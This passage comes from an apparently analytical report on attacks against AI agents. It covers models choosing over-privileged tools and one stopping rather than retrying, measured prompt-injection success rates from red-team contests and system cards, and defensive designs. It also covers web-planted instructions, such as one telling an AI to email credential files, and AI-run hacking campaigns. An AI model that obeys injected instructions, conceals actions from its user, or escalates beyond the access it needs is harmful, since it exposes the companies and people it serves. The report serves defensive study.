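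This measure misses a lot of unnecessary escalation. Once all three ordinary tools have failed, it no longer counts the use of a powerful one against the model, even though a second call to any ordinary tool would succeed. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the tasks on eight models and counted every use of a powerful tool. They also tested whether it helped to label each tool's privilege and instruct the model to prefer the least powerful option. The table shows their results for the five larger models.

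| Model | Used a powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool | Finished without one, given labels and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
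| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Kimi looks fairly restrained in the first column but reckless in the second. Claude rarely used a powerful tool, but it often left the task undone because it usually stopped and reported the errors instead of retrying. Labels alone mostly made models try the ordinary tools first and escalate later. Adding the instruction to retry at the same privilege level prevented more of the escalation.

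Early escalation depends more on the model than on the field of work. In the rerun, the average rate ranged only from 24% in healthcare to 32% in media, with business tasks at 25% and infrastructure at 30%. Every ordinary tool fails once by design, so these rates describe how models react to failure. When nothing failed, two smaller models that Parkinson and colleagues tested used a powerful tool in only 6% and 8% of tasks.

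Models also overreached in tests that involved no errors. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on requests about email, online shopping and files. Each model first chose from 20 "skills", written instructions for a type of job, some of which allowed much broader actions than others. The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests, nearly always by choosing a broader skill than they needed. When given a skill and left to choose tools, the models overreached on 43.8% to 61.2% of requests. The second range probably overstates the danger, because the researchers counted any tool beyond the smallest sufficient set as overreach, even a harmless one. They also made broad tools tempting by requiring fewer details to use them, and never told the models to prefer narrow ones.

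An attacker who has hijacked an agent can make it use its most powerful tool, so the tools it usually uses do not change how valuable it is as a target. Its usual behavior could make an attack harder to notice, though. If an HR agent often uses the database override for routine changes, one more override will not look suspicious.

### Are dangerous permissions concentrated?

PolicyLayer found that 43% of servers offer at least one dangerous tool, meaning one that destroys data or runs commands. It estimates that an agent connected to five servers would have a 94% chance of having access to one, assuming that each server is chosen independently and at random. Companies don't choose servers that way, so the exact figure is unreliable, but an agent does gain access to more dangerous tools as its owner adds connections.

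Of the 32,820 servers, 23,608 have no tools that can destroy data, and 428 have more than ten. The top 921 servers hold 40% of these tools, and about 8,300 others hold the remaining 60%. PolicyLayer's figures are therefore less extreme than its conclusion that a handful of servers carry most of the risk. Of the 783 servers with financial tools, 458 can also destroy data.

Downloads are far more concentrated among servers than tools are. In the two software registries that Stein tracked, 13 servers received 79% of all downloads on npm, and 13 servers received 43% on PyPI. A dangerous tool on one of these servers would reach far more agents than the same tool on a rarely downloaded one.

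Weak access checks, by contrast, are widespread. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a large study of MCP servers, found servers that reuse an earlier authorisation without checking who is now making the request. This flaw appeared across different categories of server and in mature projects as well as new ones. A company therefore can't assume that a modest or well-established integration is safe.

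Tool counts are also a crude measure of power. A tool that deletes a calendar entry and one that deletes a company's backups each count as one destructive tool. PolicyLayer's categories are read, write, execute, destructive, financial and other, so a tool that resets an administrator's password would probably count as an ordinary write. PolicyLayer does name identity providers, the services that manage a company's logins, among the large integrations where destructive tools are concentrated, but its scores would still miss most of the access a password-reset tool can give.

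## How often do attempts to hijack an agent succeed?

The invented help-desk example assumed that p, the share of attempts that succeed, is 5%. Measured values of p vary enormously with the model, the attacker's skill and the number of tries. Nearly all of them cover prompt injection but not stolen tokens, compromised suppliers or attacks that need no injection, such as the abuse of Instagram's account recovery. An agent's overall p may therefore be higher than any figure below.

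### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest run that spring by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. Of about 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 (about 3.4%) made an agent break its rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Participants eventually got every model to commit every type of violation they were asked to produce.

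Measured per session rather than per attempt, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, at 36.8% compared with 4.2%. An agent that reads strangers' documents may therefore be easier to hijack than one that only chats with strangers.

Gray Swan then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. The models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after a single attack per scenario, and most did so in close to 100% after ten.

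*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor contest with a harder goal, which was to make the agent take a harmful action and conceal it in its final reply. In one scenario, a marketing email makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. The number of successes kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

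These rates probably overstate how often a stranger could succeed with one email. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Larger and more capable models resisted only slightly better, if at all. The 2025 study describes GPT-4.5 as about ten times the size of GPT-4o, but found no matching gain in robustness. In the 2026 contest, the correlation between attack success rates and scores on a hard science test was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. More capable models did resist better within the Claude family, with attack success rates of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3% from the most capable model to the least. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had different attack success rates (8.5% and 4.8%) despite similar science scores. Dziemian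 and colleagues think how a developer trains its models matters more, so a company can't judge an agent's resistance from a general ranking of models.

Attacks also carried over from one model to another. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none of those collected from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes in wording, which makes it a scalable attack in Herley's sense.

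Gray Swan held further rounds of the contest up to August 2026, followed by a three-week public contest against agent software in its production form, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection.

### When the attacker adapts

A developer can test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker who fails will try something else. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google study, warns that a model trained on handwritten attacks may not resist new ones, even in the same scenario.

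*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that change only the text given to the model. Spotlighting adds markers to show which parts of the text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. A program that kept revising its attack in response to the results succeeded over 95% of the time against both. Human testers also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Dziemian and colleagues note that such methods easily beat defences with published attack success rates of 0%. *The Attacker Moves Second* bypassed 12 defences in all, and another study bypassed all eight it examined, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026).

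Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, compares how the same models fare against a weaker and a stronger attacker. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan later built a stronger version by training Shade for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting. The last column shows the results with Anthropic's "probes", software that checks the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

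| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. Even with probes in place, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 35 or more of the 40 scenarios against each model.

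Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know the details of a deployment, and repeated failures could expose them. That argument is reasonable for an agent built in-house but less reassuring for a standard product, since an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it.

### Figures for recent models

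The system card also reports results on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 contests. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. For Opus 5, the rates were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. People wrote these attacks for other models, so the benchmark measures how well old attacks transfer and is less informative about attacks designed specifically for Fable 5.1.

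The success rate also depends on the setting. With 15 attempts, attackers' success rate against Fable 5.1 was 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it called ordinary tools. In a separate browser test, 2.6% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded once Anthropic switched on its probes and a second check that blocks dangerous actions.

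When a safety filter suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 involves hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Every success by the stronger Shade attacker came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. This is a strong result for Fable 5.1, although the filter may have sent the most dangerous requests to Opus 4.8. Customers get the filter and both models, so the 56.9% figure is more relevant to them.

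Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. An agent can therefore become harder to hijack through a document and still be willing to help a malicious user who asks directly.

Customers of other developers may have less information. VentureBeat cites a test by Promptfoo, an outside company, in which attempts to bypass GPT-5.2's safety rules succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% over several turns of conversation. OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figures.

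### Why a 1% success rate is not low

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At 0.1% per attempt, the attacker needs 693 attempts for an even chance. That is a lot of emails to send to one finance department, but few for a criminal who targets many companies.

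Real attempts are not independent, and the published figures below show how much this matters. The Opus 4.5 row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The other rows come from the Fable 5.1 system card.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
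| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Opus 5, older Shade attacker, coding | 2.7% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |
| Fable 5.1, Shade, computer use | 0.07% | 200 | 13% | 14% |

The formula often predicts too many successes because some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed against half of all agents and none succeed against the other half. The average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a random agent succeeds is only 43%. The danger for a company is that its agent may be in the weaker half.

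An attack that has worked once is far more likely than a new one to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same models those attacks had originally beaten. At least half of the repeats worked on the Claude and GPT models, where at most a few percent of attempts had succeeded during the contest. An attacker who finds one working email can therefore send it to every company with a similar agent. Many campaigns will probably gain nothing, while a few will hijack a large number of agents at once.

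A low p protects some positions more than others. At 0.1%, an attempt yields an average of $50 from the hypothetical payment agent and $600 from the help-desk agent. If each attempt costs $100, a thief would no longer profit from attacking the payment agent but would still profit from attacking the help-desk agent. Models that are better at resisting hijacking would therefore lead attackers to focus on the positions with the greatest reach.

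### Will better models solve the problem?

There is a serious case that agents are becoming harder to hijack. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, none of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios succeeded against it in the company's own software, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling it "our least prompt injectable model yet". Progress over a longer period looks even better. Opus 4.5 failed 63% of the time on a benchmark that allowed 100 attempts. The later Claude Mythos Preview stayed near zero after 100 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark from the 2025 contest, according to hugobowne's *Prompt Injection Robustness*. Cheaper models are improving too. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes a clear gain for Claude Haiku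 5.5, which Anthropic designed for the quick, repetitive work that many business agents do.

The main reply is that these scores depend on the attacks in the test. In July, The Decoder reported a 2.0% attack success rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, Anthropic's figure for the same model was 4.8%. In between, the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, although Anthropic had also changed which safety filters were on during the test. With safeguards off, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven of the new browser test's 110 scenarios. The largest change was in Shade's success rate against Opus 5, which rose from 2.7% to 90.9%. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

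Better models have clearly made casual attacks much less likely to work, and a company benefits from choosing a resistant model and keeping the safeguards on. But the evidence does not support treating p as zero for an attacker who has time to prepare, and the positions with the greatest reach are the ones worth that effort. For those positions, a company should plan for the model being fooled.

### Designs that limit the damage

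One approach keeps untrusted text away from the component that chooses actions. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) surveys several systems of this kind, including CaMeL, which separates a trusted sequence of steps from untrusted content and tracks where each piece of data came from. At the wholesaler, one model would see only the company's instructions and write a plan to read the invoice, find the matching order and pay the supplier's account on file. A second model, with no tools, would read the invoice and extract the number and the amount. Ordinary software would then carry out the plan and refuse to send money to an account number that came from the email.

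A hidden instruction in the PDF could not add a step to the plan, but it could change the amount, so the company would still need to check the amount against the order. This design is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, because the stranger's text no longer carries the company's authority.

An agent that must plan before it reads anything is less flexible. Its plan can't cover an unusual request from a supplier, and an agent whose job is to do whatever customers' emails request can hardly have such a plan at all. Abaev and colleagues note that most of these systems need a map of permitted steps before deployment, which limits how well they handle unforeseen situations. They also cite work in which strict rules on tool inputs cut successful attacks to nearly 0%, but people had to write those rules by hand.

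AgentGuardian instead tries to learn the rules by recording an agent's normal work during a trial period. It then permits only the kinds of inputs and sequences of tool calls that it recorded. It may block a legitimate job that never came up in the trial, and it could permit an attack that occurred during the trial. Any claim of a near-zero attack success rate should come with the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes, because an agent that refused every task would also have a rate of zero.

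A simpler rule is never to let one agent combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders, the combination Parkinson and colleagues warned about. Removing any one of the three blocks the leak they described. For instance, an agent that searches executives' email could keep its access to private messages if it couldn't send anything outside the company. A person or a more restricted program would then have to reply to customers.

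Splitting the work between two agents does not necessarily satisfy the rule. If one agent reads strangers' emails and summarizes them for another that holds private data and can send messages, an injected instruction may reach the second agent through a summary. Parisel's graph of influence would show this connection. The rule also does little against sabotage or fraud. An agent that reads outsiders' text and can delete backups can do lasting harm without private data or an outgoing channel, so the company would have to remove its power to delete or require human approval for deletions.

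## Where have attackers aimed so far?

No public record lists AI deployments by their permissions and shows which ones attackers chose. The five collections below come closest. A non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative runs the first, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs the second. MITRE is a non-profit that does research for the US government, and OWASP is a volunteer organisation for software security. The telecoms company Verizon publishes its breach report every year.

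| Collection | Who enters cases | What counts as a case | Does it record position and permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether to accept it | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | It names the developer and deployer, but permissions appear only if a news report mentions them |
| OECD AI incident monitor | Software that collects and sorts news articles | Events in which AI causes harm or plausibly could | No |
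| MITRE ATLAS case studies | Companies and researchers submit them, and MITRE reviews them | Attacks on AI systems, real or staged | Often indirectly, through the steps of the attack |
| OWASP list of agent incidents | Volunteers working from public reports | Attacks and security flaws involving agents | Sometimes, in a short summary |
| Verizon *Data Breach Investigations Report* | Investigators, insurers, police forces and others share cases with Verizon | Security incidents of every kind; a "breach" requires confirmed disclosure of data | It records the type of asset, but not what an AI agent could do with it |

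The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor mostly cover harm done by AI, such as deepfakes, bad chatbot advice and driverless car crashes, so a rise in their totals is weak evidence about attacks on agents. MITRE ATLAS is more useful for a threat model because it describes each attack step by step and labels it as an incident or an exercise. But it has only dozens of cases, all submitted voluntarily.

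Verizon's dataset has by far the most cases of actual crime. It codes each case by attacker, action and asset, so an intruder who used a chatbot's stolen token would probably appear under stolen credentials. The dataset may therefore include attacks on AI agents that can't be identified as such.

### Nine cases under one rule

To compare cases from such different collections, this section counts a case only if an outsider used an AI system's permissions or tokens. This excludes attacks in which the only AI belonged to the attacker. For example, *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own* (Alger, 2026) reports an intrusion in which the attacker broke into a server for running code, and an AI agent then explored the victim's cloud systems with keys found there. The rule also excludes failed attempts. In July 2025, someone slipped an instruction to wipe users' files and cloud resources into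 Amazon's Q coding assistant, but a formatting mistake stopped it from running.

The table gives nine well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026. It is a selection, not a census.

| Case | Position | Route | Gain | Exploited or demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Sales chatbot connected to customers' Salesforce records | Stolen OAuth tokens | Business records from more than 700 organisations, some containing further keys | Exploited |
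| Instagram | Account recovery | Requests through the normal channel | Control of other people's accounts | Exploited |
| Nx | Coding assistants on developers' computers | Compromised software package | Help in finding files with keys and passwords | Exploited |
| Postmark-mcp | Email tool for agents | Malicious update by the tool's publisher | Copies of outgoing emails | Exploited |
| Cline | Agent that sorts bug reports | Prompt injection in a bug report | A way to publish an unauthorised version of a coding tool | Exploited |
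| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Office assistant that reads email and files | Prompt injection by email | Internal documents | Demonstrated |
| GitHub's MCP server | Coding agent with access to private code | Prompt injection in a public bug report | Private code | Demonstrated |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Sales agent | Prompt injection through a web form | Customer contact records | Demonstrated |
| ServiceNow | Agents for IT support | Posing as an employee with only an email address | A new administrator account | Demonstrated |

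Three of the four demonstrations used prompt injection, but only one of the five exploited cases did. Nine cases are too few to establish a rate, but the difference suggests that research on hijacking, which is mostly about injection, may not match what criminals do. Four of the five exploited cases involved a product or component that many organisations or developers shared. None of the nine cases involved an agent that pays invoices or edits personnel records.

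Criminals have continued to target shared components. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), Google's threat researchers have followed TeamPCP, a group that corrupts packages in public software registries to steal credentials. Since April 2026, the group has used malware that can also poison the files AI coding assistants load when they start work. The group sells what it steals or shares it with extortion gangs.

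### Instructions planted on the web

A scan of the web can find attacks that failed, whereas case lists depend on a victim noticing something. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known prompt injection phrases. The archive collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Many of the early matches were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove them.

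Most of the remaining kinds of instruction were not attempts at theft. SecurityWeek lists harmless pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away from a site, tricks to improve search rankings and helpful guidance for AI systems, along with some malicious attacks. A small number tried to extract data. One told the AI to email a file listing the computer's accounts, along with everything in a folder that usually holds login keys. Researchers had published prompts for sophisticated attacks in 2025, but Google did not find significant numbers of such attacks and concluded that attackers had not yet used that research at scale.

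The scan left out social media, and an archive of public pages cannot include emails or private documents. The results are therefore more relevant to agents that browse the web than to an invoice agent, which reads little besides emails and private documents.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security company Forcepoint found ten live injections on web pages, meant to commit financial fraud, destroy data, steal keys to online services or do other harm. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani considers a browser AI low-risk if it can only summarise pages, because the harm grows with the AI's privileges. The magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* covers two campaigns found by another company, Zscaler. One used fake software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated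 a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them.

These attackers did not need to know which agents were powerful. Instructions to make a payment work only on an agent that can make one, so an attacker can publish a page containing them and wait for such an agent to read it. This partly avoids the problem Herley described, that attackers struggle to tell good targets from bad ones.

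Some attackers wanted an approval instead of money or data. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports the first case it has observed of hidden instructions meant to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Such a system decides which advertisements the public sees.

None of these scans shows how many agents obeyed. They are evidence of what attackers tried, and only weak evidence of what they gained.

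### Decoys

A decoy can record what attackers do when they think they have found a real system. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026 on decoys that posed as servers running AI models. Most came from two internet addresses that spent eleven days testing which models would respond. Another company, Pillar Security, recorded about 35,000 sessions on its decoys and linked them to a business that resold access to other people's models.

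Many of these visitors apparently wanted free computing, which has little to do with what a model is permitted to do. The decoys also mostly looked like models with no mailbox or payment queue attached, so researchers can't tell from them whether attackers prefer powerful agents. A better test would use two decoys that are equally easy to reach, one that appears able to reset passwords and one that only answers questions, and compare how long attackers persist with each.

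### Campaigns run by AI agents

In several 2026 campaigns, AI agents did most of the attacking. These campaigns do not meet the counting rule because their targets were mainly ordinary software, but they offer unusually good evidence on the cost of an attempt.

The best documented case began four days after PaperCut, which makes software for managing printers, published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. According to GreyNoise, an attacker who probably spoke Russian compared the patched and unpatched versions of the software, built a practice network and developed a working attack. The attacker used OpenAI's Codex, a program for running coding agents, with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and went from an empty workspace to running code on a real victim's server in just under four hours. The next morning, hundreds of agents launched the full campaign and broke into 11 organisations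 in 26 seconds.

In all, the attacker compromised at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The attacker harvested credentials from 280 servers and more sensitive system or network secrets from 147, but gained full control of the Windows network at only 12 organisations, which took between 5 and 144 minutes. That number is low partly because the attacker had not followed up every break-in when GreyNoise last looked.

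A second investigation, Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, concludes that AI contributed no new kind of attack and mainly reduced the human effort. One recovered script sorted 291 failures by cause, including 161 in which the attack started but did not return the expected output and 60 in which it ran but could not create an administrator account. Other scripts built new target lists based on particular failures and could retry for up to 100 rounds. Retrying with so little effort would also weaken the protection that an AI agent gets from a low p.

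### What $25 buys

*AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reconstructs the other large campaign from a server that the security company Gambit recovered. One operator used three open-source agent programs to search for weaknesses, break in and coordinate the work. Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies. The operator typed 1,951 prompts over 260 sessions, only a few for each target.

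The $25 in the title is the average cost of a completed scan for weaknesses, not of a successful break-in. Scans averaged $25.46 and ranged from $3.13 to $79.31. Sela estimates that the operator spent $12,000 to $18,000 on AI models over about seven weeks, or roughly $440 to $670 for each of the 27 known victims from September. The true average per victim is probably lower because the campaign had many earlier victims. None of these figures includes the operator's time.

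Press accounts differ on some details. Sela's opening says the operator installed skimmers, scripts that copy card details at the checkout, on five companies' websites. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) reports 19 named victims and more than 100 other sites. Sela calls the report interim and relies partly on the agents' own logs, so the counts may change, but the main finding about cost does not depend on them.

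A later campaign appears to have been even cheaper. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) summarises research by the security company SOCRadar, which found another operator's server open on the internet. In November this operator used Strix, one of the programs from the retail campaign, against 26 payment and affiliate providers. Three payment companies lost 737,793 card numbers in total, including 400,250 that had not expired. SOCRadar has only medium confidence that AI agents carried out the thefts and not just the scanning.

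These prices change which positions are worth attacking. The hypothetical payment agent, which yielded an average of $50 per attempt at a 0.1% success rate, was not worth attacking at $100 an attempt but would be at $25. Hijacking an AI agent may cost more than scanning a shop's website, but an attacker who can automate the scanning can probably automate much of the hijacking too.

When attacks take fewer resources, one person can also take on more important targets. Check Point describes a single operator who used commercial AI to compromise nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, reaching tax records, patient files and electoral systems.

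### Testing the three predictions

The prediction that attackers choose the most exposed positions fits well with where they get in. Schools and other educational organisations had 204 of the 440 compromised PaperCut servers, while finance and insurance had six. GreyNoise considers the campaign opportunistic and thinks the pattern mostly reflects who buys PaperCut. The gains were also as uneven as the prediction implies. In the retail campaign, all 600,000 stolen card records came from two companies.

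Power mattered more once the attackers were inside. Blackpoint Cyber found that the PaperCut attacker's software counted a server as finished only after completing later steps, such as gaining administrator access and collecting information about the victim's network. The operator of the retail campaign had agents scan a company first, then asked them whether the results offered "anything worth doing here". An attacker who can scan for $25 does not need to guess from outside which targets are valuable. Attackers may therefore break in first wherever systems are exposed, then decide where to spend further effort based on how much reach each system gives them.

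Espionage provides the strongest evidence that some attackers start with valuable targets. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Attacking 30 chosen targets differs greatly from attacking hundreds of unpatched print servers. Among the nine hijacks, Instagram's account recovery best fits the prediction that attackers seek valuable targets, since almost all its value lay in its authority to control access. But it was also open to the public, so it fits the prediction that attackers seek exposed targets equally well. No case shows an attacker passing over easy agents to reach a well-defended one, but records of attacks seldom include the targets an attacker ignored.

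Attacks on shared suppliers yield more than the suppliers' small share of deployments would suggest. In the Drift case, attackers used a single set of stolen tokens to open records at more than 700 organisations. The November card thefts fit this pattern, because a payment processor holds cards from many merchants. The operator behind them targeted only 26 providers but took more card numbers than the retail campaign's known total. Nobody has shown that the same person ran both campaigns, so this is not evidence that a criminal learned to move from shops to their suppliers.

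### Why the record is skewed

Investigators learned the details of these campaigns largely by obtaining the attackers' own files. The PaperCut attacker and the November card thief both left servers open to the internet. Gambit also recovered the retail operator's server, and investigators discovered the scale of the Mexican break-ins only after recovering material from the attacker. The record therefore best covers careless attackers who hit many targets, and it would not include a spy who hijacked one executive's email agent and left no evidence.

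Breach-notice laws also distort the record of attacks. In the United States and the European Union, they mainly cover personal data, so a company usually has to report the loss of customer records but may only have to tell its bank if it pays a fake supplier. Stolen trade secrets can also stay private. This makes data theft look more common relative to fraud and sabotage than it probably is.

The OECD monitor depends on news coverage, which favours incidents with large numbers. 737,793 stolen cards make a better headline than one reset password, even an administrator's. Security companies also have a commercial reason to publicise attacks that their products address.

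Researchers test the systems they can access, such as an office assistant they can buy or a public coding agent, and a new prompt injection may earn them a bounty or a conference talk. They can rarely test the agent that a company has built to run its payroll. A hijacked agent's actions can look normal in the logs, so the company might record a diverted salary as ordinary fraud. The lack of known attacks on payroll and invoice agents is therefore poor evidence that attackers aren't targeting them.

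## What can an attacker gain from an AI system that manages identities?

Two of the nine cases described earlier involved AI systems that control who can use an account: Instagram's account recovery tool and ServiceNow's IT support agents. An attacker who misuses such a system mainly gains access to the accounts it can open.

### How one change opens other accounts

An identity system records who has an account, how each person proves who they are and what each account may do. Staff or software change these records constantly, because people forget passwords, lose phones and change jobs. Many accounts use two-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

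| Change | Ordinary reason | What an attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Reset a password | Someone has forgotten it | That person's account, until the owner notices the lockout |
| Link a new email address | Someone has changed provider | Future codes and reset links for the account |
| Reset the second factor | Someone has lost a phone | A way past two-factor authentication |
| Create an account | A new employee starts | A login with no real owner to notice misuse |
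| Assign a role | Someone changes jobs | More power for an account the attacker already controls |

Suppose an attacker persuades an AI help-desk agent to reset a sales manager's password. Many companies use single sign-on, where one login opens every application an employee needs, so the reset may give the attacker the manager's email, customer records and expense claims. The attacker could also use the mailbox to receive password reset links for outside services. If the attacker can also assign the administrator role to this account, they can reset other people's passwords without the AI agent, so fixing the agent at that point would not remove the attacker.

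Some companies create accounts automatically from personnel records, so an HR agent may have part of this power too.

Account recovery is the hardest of these jobs to do safely, because a person who is locked out can't prove their identity in the usual way, so the system has to accept other evidence. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) describes recognising a person's usual device and familiar locations, and offering an optional selfie video. An impostor may be able to fake some of this evidence, but if the company demands too much of it, genuine owners will lose their accounts for good.

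### The Instagram case

In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram and began offering it to people locked out of their accounts, starting with select cases in the United States and Canada (Meta, 2026). Meta says on its product page that the assistant can reset passwords, set up two-factor authentication and change contact information, though some of these abilities are not yet available on Instagram. A recovery tool has to accept requests from people who are not logged in, so it is necessarily highly exposed to attackers.

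Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains what went wrong with High Touch Support, the company's AI-assisted recovery tool. A locked-out user could ask the tool to email a password reset link. The system should have rejected any address that did not match the one on the account, but because of a bug, it sent the link to whatever address the requester gave. The requester could then choose a new password and, if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, log in.

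Meta told users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026) that the abuse lasted from 17 April to 31 May 2026. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected, an average of about 450 a day, though the real pace probably varied a lot. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted accounts without two-factor authentication whose password someone had reset through the tool and which an intruder had probably entered. Some of those people may have been genuine owners recovering their accounts, so the figure is an upper bound.

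The Star's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026), which carries a New York Times investigation, cites a larger figure from internal Meta documents: roughly 34,000 affected accounts. Attackers breached 20,000 of these and changed the user names of more than 3,500. For the other 14,000 or so, an attacker may have obtained a reset but failed to log in.

Some attackers posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior Space Force official. Others took short user names, which collectors prize, with an alleged resale value of more than half a million dollars, according to the cybercrime news site Krebs on Security (2026). Every intruder could also read the accounts' direct messages, which would have interested a spy more. Meta told Nebraska that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had accessed.

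The damage could also spread beyond Instagram. Meta warned users that an intruder might have entered Facebook or Threads accounts connected to the stolen one. A single reset could therefore expose more than one account, even though these were consumer accounts and not company logins.

Meta says it disabled the recovery tool on the day it discovered the abuse, cancelled the outstanding reset links and required the owners of affected accounts to verify their identity again. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that takeovers continued after the company announced a fix. According to Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), Meta paused only this tool and kept the rest of its AI support running.

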